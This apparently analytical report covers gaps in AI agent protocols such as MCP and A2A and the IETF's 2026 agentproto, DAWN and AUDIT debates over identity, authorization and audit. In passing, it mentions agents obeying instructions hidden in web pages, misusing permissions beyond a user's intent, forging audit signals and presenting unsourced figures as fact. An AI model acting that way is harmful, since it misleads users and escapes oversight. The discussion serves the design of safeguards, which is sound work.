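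*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, June 2026) compares five protocols on whether a group of agents could use them to make decisions together under human oversight. One of the five is ERC-8004, a draft standard that records agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

| Protocol | Admitting members | Structured debate | Voting and recording dissent | Escalation to a human | Audit |
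|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| A2A | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ACP | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ANP | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ERC-8004 | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |

Audit here means a log that reveals tampering and lets someone reconstruct a decision. A2A has an extension that labels related requests but does not create such a log. MCP received a "partial" rating because its sessions and structured replies left some record, but that reason has weakened since MCP dropped sessions in July 2026.

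Kang and Diponegoro rate human escalation in A2A as absent, but an agent can pause a task to ask for authorization, and the request can travel up the chain of agents until it reaches a person. A2A does not define which decisions require this, so "partial" would be a fairer rating. Kang and Diponegoro also date A2A's transfer to the Linux Foundation a year too late, and assess ACP separately although it had already merged into A2A.

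### Which missing guarantees belong in the protocol

The case for a rule on context ownership is strong. The maintainers already require the same kind of check for tasks, and a matching MUST for contexts would take little work and need no new message format. The end-to-end argument is a reason to leave the rule out, because the server has all the information it needs to do the check without help from the protocol. If several clients share a conversation on purpose, its owner would need a way to admit the others.

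Proof of who started a chain needs a common standard even more, because no single agent can supply it. C can check a signature only if A and B pass it on in a form that C understands. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting identity, delegation and accountability in a separate set of protocols that would work alongside both A2A and MCP. A separate layer could serve several protocols and change independently of them, much as encrypting DNS lookups required no change to DNSSEC. However, *InterSAGE* is a position paper and leaves performance tests and detailed proofs for later. A2A would still have to tell agents when to require the extra proof, or a malicious agent could omit it.

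A protocol cannot establish that an agent is good at what its card advertises, but it can provide a standard way for an outside assessor to sign a statement about a skill, as Lotfi and colleagues propose. Clients would then have to decide which assessors to trust, as browsers do with certificate authorities. Even an honest assessment would not show what the agent does with a particular client's data. The client cannot check this either, because the agent's execution is opaque, so the client still needs a contract or should not send the data.

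A protocol can provide only part of what an audit needs. Each company can log its own agents' actions, but an investigator who wants to follow Maria's request from A to C needs those logs to use shared identifiers. A protocol could require these, along with signed receipts for each handover. The records would show what one agent sent to another, but not what happened inside either of them. Eon's assistant had a related problem: it received figures from another agent with no sign of where they came from and presented them as fact. Schifter's team therefore wrote an extension that sends the database query and the age of the data along with the figures.

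A2A does not need to include voting or debate. Most tasks have one client and one remote agent, with nothing to vote on, and groups that want a voting procedure can build one on top. Kang and Diponegoro likewise conclude that governance needs a layer above the existing protocols. Which actions need a person's approval also depends on the business, since a hospital and a travel agency will set different rules. But the protocol can ensure that whoever must approve a request knows which agent made it and what action it is requesting, and A2A does not yet do this for Maria.

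## The IETF's 2026 debate over an agent protocol charter

MCP and A2A lack several guarantees about identity and authorization, areas that IETF groups already work on. In 2026 a group of engineers asked the IETF to charter a working group on Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto). At a session in Vienna on 23 July, people voted 154 to 51 in favour of forming the group, and 124 to 38 against its proposed scope.

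The session's draft minutes, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (IETF, 2026), record the polls and the main remarks. Orie Steele, one of the two chairs, used an AI model to compile the minutes from the note-takers' records and the online chat, and marked the speakers' names as provisional.

### From a side meeting to a draft charter

Jonathan Rosenberg and a colleague brought a rough charter to an informal side meeting on agent communication, which they held at the IETF's November 2025 meeting in Montréal. About as many people attended online as the 125 who came in person. The colleague's *Agentic AI communications* (IETF, 2026) lists questions that standards might answer, including how agents find each other, how users control agents that hold their credentials, and how people stay involved in decisions. The colleague wanted standards mainly for agents that deal with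 tools or with other companies' agents, and saw less need to standardise how people talk to their own agents.

The IETF next held a BoF called CATALIST in Shenzhen on 18 March 2026. According to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, participants were to survey agent work at the W3C, the Linux Foundation and 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards, and identify what the IETF could take on. The session was not meant to form a working group. In slides published by the IETF (2026), the charter's backers said they expected to be ready for a group-forming BoF in July.

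Suresh Krishnan of Cisco requested the session in May. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) lists nine proponents, including engineers from Alibaba, China Mobile, Huawei and Nokia. The IETF approved the session on 11 June.

Dave Raggett of the W3C described an earlier version of the charter with three products: an informational document describing a framework, a protocol for sessions, and a protocol for agents to work together, probably based on A2A. By July, the charter no longer included the collaboration protocol and instead gave A2A as an example of something that could run on top of the session protocol. The framework had become a standards-track document, and the scope had expanded to include communication between people and their agents.

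The session protocol would keep a long interaction together across several agents and kinds of media. In the proponents' example, a user who has asked an agent to book a business trip decides to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The cancellation has to reach the hotel's agent quickly, even if a large file is in transit, and must not disturb the agent handling the flight.

### What the draft left out

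The slides for the Vienna session, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (IETF, 2026), list five exclusions:

- discovery of AI agents
- the definition of AI models, agents' reasoning algorithms and the business logic of particular tools
- standards for how agents behave, decide or plan
- "AI agent behavioral security"
- the design of user interfaces and the way applications display an agent's output

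The full charter text in the same slides includes only the last four. It omits discovery, although the chairs told participants to take that subject to another BoF. A chair who later had to rule on a proposal about discovery would have found the slide clearer than the charter.

The draft also delegated two guarantees that it described as necessary. It said that agents need a verifiable identity distinct from their users', and that protection over untrusted networks requires "delegated authorization across AI Agent chains". Maria's assistant and the agents after it lack this in A2A. But any extensions to OAuth were to come from the OAuth working group, and any extensions for agent identity from WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), which works on identity for running software. Agentproto would describe how the parts fit together, and could only ask another group to change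 its protocol. The chairs wrote "we cannot direct it" on their slide about related groups.

### "AI agent behavioral security"

The draft's one example of the behavioural security it excludes is preventing a model from hallucinating (presenting invented information as fact). No communication protocol can do that, because the error arises inside the model. The draft makes an exception for reducing the harm through "protocol-level user confirmation".

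Suppose a travel agent program mistakenly treats a hotel room as refundable and is about to pay for it. A protocol could require the program to send the user a standard request that names the hotel, the price and the agent that wants to pay, and let the hotel's system refuse any payment without a recorded answer. This would go further than MCP, where a server cannot check whether anyone asked the user. Such a request could also show Maria which agent wants access to her company's files.

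Asking the user to confirm may not catch the mistake, because the program that made it also writes the request and may repeat that the room is refundable. Since user interfaces were out of scope, no rule would govern how clearly an application shows the request. People who receive many such requests also stop reading them, a problem that the co-organiser of the Montréal meeting had raised as "prompt fatigue".

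The wording of the exclusion was also much broader than its example. "Behavioral security" could cover an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page, or one that uses its permissions for something its user never intended. But the draft also required the framework to account for "dynamic behavioral boundaries" and to describe the evidence that agents' operations should leave. Because a charter works as a contract, a chair could have cited the exclusion to reject a proposal that another paragraph called for.

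In Vienna, Altanai Bisht objected to excluding the subject entirely. Bisht wanted the protocol to carry audit signals that would let applications detect misuse such as fake calls and synthetic media, but did not expect the protocol to solve deepfakes. Such signals would fit the end-to-end argument, because applications would still do the detecting, using evidence they could not produce alone. A dishonest agent could omit or forge the signals, so they would help only if receivers could verify them and were willing to distrust traffic without them. Still, excluding only the prevention of hallucinations could have met Bisht's objection. Zaheduzzaman Sarker, one of the proponents, said that passing context across boundaries was itself about traceability and accountability, which suggests that some proponents were open to the idea.

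### Two polls, one room

The IETF's attendance list for the session has 368 names, and about 200 people answered most of the polls.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
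| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on the draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Will you help write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The results on scope and formation are compatible because the formation question asked about a charter "based on" the draft. Someone who wanted a group with a different scope could vote no on scope and yes on formation, and many people must have done so. If all 124 people who rejected the scope also answered the formation question, at least 68 of them voted for the group, because only 56 people voted against it or had no opinion.

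The vote on scope does not show what people wanted instead. Stephen Farrell and Brian Trammell asked for a smaller scope. Pamela Dingle listed subjects that might be missing, such as how to revoke an agent's access once a session has started. Arnaud Taddei wanted the group to drop the framework and concentrate on combining voice, video and text. Laurent Ciavaglia, a proponent, cautioned at the end against confusing "is it correct" with "is it complete".

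The minutes label the polls "Not binding," and the chairs still had to confirm consensus on the mailing list, where the 51 opponents' objections would need answers.

The last row, on willingness to implement the protocols, may matter most for any guarantee the group eventually writes. Only 42 people said they would implement them, although the chairs added this question during the session and far fewer people answered it. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already handled sessions and context at scale, would rebuild on a new IETF layer. Supporters had a partial answer, because an MCP representative had proposed a change to the charter, and Dapeng Liu of Alibaba took this as a sign of willingness to cooperate.

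### Whether agents need a session protocol

Mark Nottingham, who had chaired the group that wrote HTTP/2, asked why building context management into a protocol was better than handling it at the endpoints. Richard Barnes thought it looked like a problem for applications, and noted that none of the IETF's main protocols, from DNS to SSH, let users pause and resume. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that the next version of MCP, due five days later, would remove sessions. But Rosenberg thought MCP's difficulty in combining sessions with large numbers of servers showed the need for a protocol designed to support both.

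Ted Hardie suggested narrowing the work by having the charter describe a protocol for passing context between several parties across trust boundaries, so that people working on MCP and A2A would not see it as a replacement. Trammell wanted to go further and standardise only the minimum that agents need, perhaps an identifier that travels with the work and simple rules for passing it on. The group could then define what A2A's context identifier means.

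Trammell's version could help close the gap that Lotfi and colleagues found in A2A's conversations. A common definition could settle who owns a context and who may join it, without requiring A2A to change its transport. But an identifier should not grant access by itself. Dick Hardt, who edited OAuth 2.0, described a design in which a "mission" connects many interactions that pursue one goal. Hardie replied that a token linking a request to a mission differs from a token authorising an action, and that he wanted to keep the two separate. MCP's maintainers adopted a similar rule for handles the same month.

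### Authorization and ownership

Farrell made the strongest case for waiting. He said the authorization information agents would have to pass to each other was very complicated, and nobody had produced a proof of concept showing it could be handled safely. He suggested dropping the framework, letting others build a proof of concept, and then deciding which gaps the IETF should fill.

Cullen Jennings, another proponent, agreed that some uses might not be solvable with reasonable security today, but saw that as a reason to bring the work to the IETF, which has high standards for security and privacy. He and Farrell disagreed mainly about whether a standards group is a good place to find out if something can be made safe. The history of OAuth 2.0 supports Farrell's view of the framework, because publishing a flexible framework before its parts were ready left some gaps open for about a decade.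 But if everybody waits, companies will keep deploying agents with the methods they have. Suhas Nandakumar, who spoke as an implementer, complained of dozens of agent frameworks with incompatible transports and security gaps.

Krishnan answered that authorization did not belong in agentproto. He expected the OAuth group to settle what an agent may do and how to communicate that policy, and said the framework would only show how the existing pieces fit together. This would keep the IETF from creating two rival authorization systems and give the work to people who know the attacks on OAuth. But Kathleen Moriarty asked in the chat whether the OAuth community was represented, and wrote that people had found OAuth a poor fit for agents. Hardt and others were already working on alternatives. Krishnan's plan also depends on the OAuth group agreeing to do the work, because agentproto cannot assign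 it to them.

Naveed Ihsanullah asked whether the group's planned gap analysis would list a durable owner, meaning someone who remains responsible for an agent, or would assume that another group was covering it. The draft did not cover durable ownership. It called for audits of agents and the ability to revoke their access, but sessions end and credentials expire. If an agent orders the wrong goods in March and the buyer disputes the bill in June, the records may show only that a program with a valid token placed the order. The minutes contain no direct reply to Ihsanullah. Thomas Hardjono also asked whether the framework would let people designate who is legally liable for an agent, and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested.

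### Which groups accepted the missing work

| Left out of agentproto | Group expected to supply it | What that group had taken on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding other agents | DAWN | Basic public information about an agent, but not search, identity management or judgements of trust |
| Agent identity | WIMSE | Identity of running software, but not of people |
| Authorization | OAuth | Ways to pass permissions between services, with agents still under discussion |
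| Behavioural security | None named | Nothing |
| A durable owner | None named | Nothing |
| Models, reasoning and planning | None, left to developers | Not applicable |
| User interfaces | None, left to product makers | Not applicable |

WIMSE's original charter, from 2024, defines a workload as a running instance of software and excludes personal identities. It is therefore better suited to identifying which program is making a request than to establishing who is accountable for that program later. The OAuth group had already adopted drafts on passing a user's identity and permissions along a chain of services, even across organisations, which is much of what A2A needs. But the group wrote those drafts for services in general, whereas the agentproto draft called for permissions that vary with an agent's behaviour.

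Leaving models and planning to developers is easier to defend. Companies cooperate through A2A partly because they can keep both private, and the charter of the Model Context Protocol's group on agents also excludes internal choices about planning, memory and model selection.

Discovery has the clearest home. The IESG approved a charter for DAWN, or *Discovery of Agents With Names* (IETF, 2026), on 22 October. The group will specify how a client obtains the minimum public information about an agent, such as its address, its type and the protocols it uses. The charter mentions three settings: a local network such as a shop's, a single organisation, and organisations that already trust each other. Five subjects are out of scope in the first phase:

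- catalogues of agents' capabilities
- communication after the initial discovery
- indexing and searching for agents across the wider internet
- identity management for agents, tools and skills
- methods of managing and evaluating trust, beyond securing the exchange itself

The draft that the IETF opened for comment in August had a shorter list of eight exclusions. The writers dropped the exclusions for registering agents and finding discovery servers, but they added a sentence near the top that rules out matchmaking, ranking and selection, so the scope is not broader in every respect.

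DAWN's scope therefore includes discovery but excludes evaluating trust, so it omits the guarantee A2A's users need most at that stage, that somebody vouches for the skills an agent claims. Under the agentproto draft, agents would have selected each other by their capabilities, but the draft provided no way to check them.

DAWN may also repeat DNSSEC's treatment of privacy. Its charter commits the group to providing integrity for all the discovery information exchanged, but on privacy it commits the group only to using, where possible, existing protocols that provide the needed support. As with DNS, a query can be more sensitive than its answer, for example when someone looks for an agent that handles debt or cancer treatment. The group will consider building on DNS, which now has encrypted lookups, so it could protect such queries from eavesdroppers without designing anything new.

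Another IETF effort is an example of a successful handover. The AIPREF group is writing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, notes that the group's work does not enforce those preferences, authenticate the programs that collect the content, or check whether AI companies comply. A separate group, Web Bot Auth, has taken up authentication. Its work will let a website identify the crawler that is visiting, but not see what the crawler's owner does with the pages.

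The W3C's agent work covers more of the subjects that DAWN and agentproto excluded or delegated. A draft charter by its Semantic Agent Communication Community Group covers identity, delegation, descriptions of capabilities, models of an agent's intent, and logs. In April, another W3C community group on agent protocols discussed a gap in its coverage of audits (*public-agentprotocol@w3.org from April 2026 by thread*, W3C, 2026). But W3C community groups do not issue W3C standards. The semantic group also works on shared meanings rather than enforcement, and a shared vocabulary would not by itself prove that Maria had authorised a request.

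### After Vienna

*IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) reported that the IETF had "chartered" agentproto "with strong consensus" in July, and also reported the vote against its scope. The IETF had taken a poll but had not chartered the group. At the end of the Vienna session, Charles Eckel, the responsible Area Director, promised a new mailing list, where the chairs were to reopen the scope, and encouraged people to keep refining the charter. A charter would still have needed public comment and the IESG's approval.

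It is unclear whether the IESG later approved a charter for agentproto. DAWN's October charter mentions agentproto as an example of the groups it will coordinate with, so the IESG may have approved agentproto by then, or the writers may only have expected it to. The agenda of a November BoF also listed agentproto as related work, alongside established groups. Neither document gives agentproto's exclusions, so the July list is best read as a rejected first draft.

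The November BoF, at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, was about auditing. Mirja Kühlewind had proposed it in May under the name Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). Kühlewind (2026) argued that agents working across several services make accountability difficult. In one of the first responses, Thomas Fossati said that the proposal overlapped considerably with WIMSE and OAuth (*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, IETF archive, 2026). The proposers told the OAuth group, in an email asking for feedback, that they would probably depend on its work.

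The IETF declined the AUDIT request on 6 July, so there was no separate session on audits when Bisht and Ihsanullah asked about them in Vienna. By November the subject had its own session, with time set aside for the difference between logging and auditing, for privacy, and for a draft charter. According to the IETF's agenda, the chairs planned to ask the room questions at the end, much as in Vienna.

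The OAuth and WIMSE groups also met jointly in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports a discussion of an ambiguity in OAuth, whose client identifiers do not clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. The difference matters when an agent creates a second agent to do part of a job, because a service may need to know which copy is making the request, which program that copy runs, or only whether it has permission.

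Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, which supports Ihsanullah's request for a durable owner. But Flanagan warns that identifiers meant to establish trust could let companies link everything a person's agents do. An agent searching for a flight may reveal its user's medical condition, budget and plans for a job interview. A service can check that an agent has permission without learning who granted it, so a group that took on durable ownership would have to decide who may look up the owner, and when.
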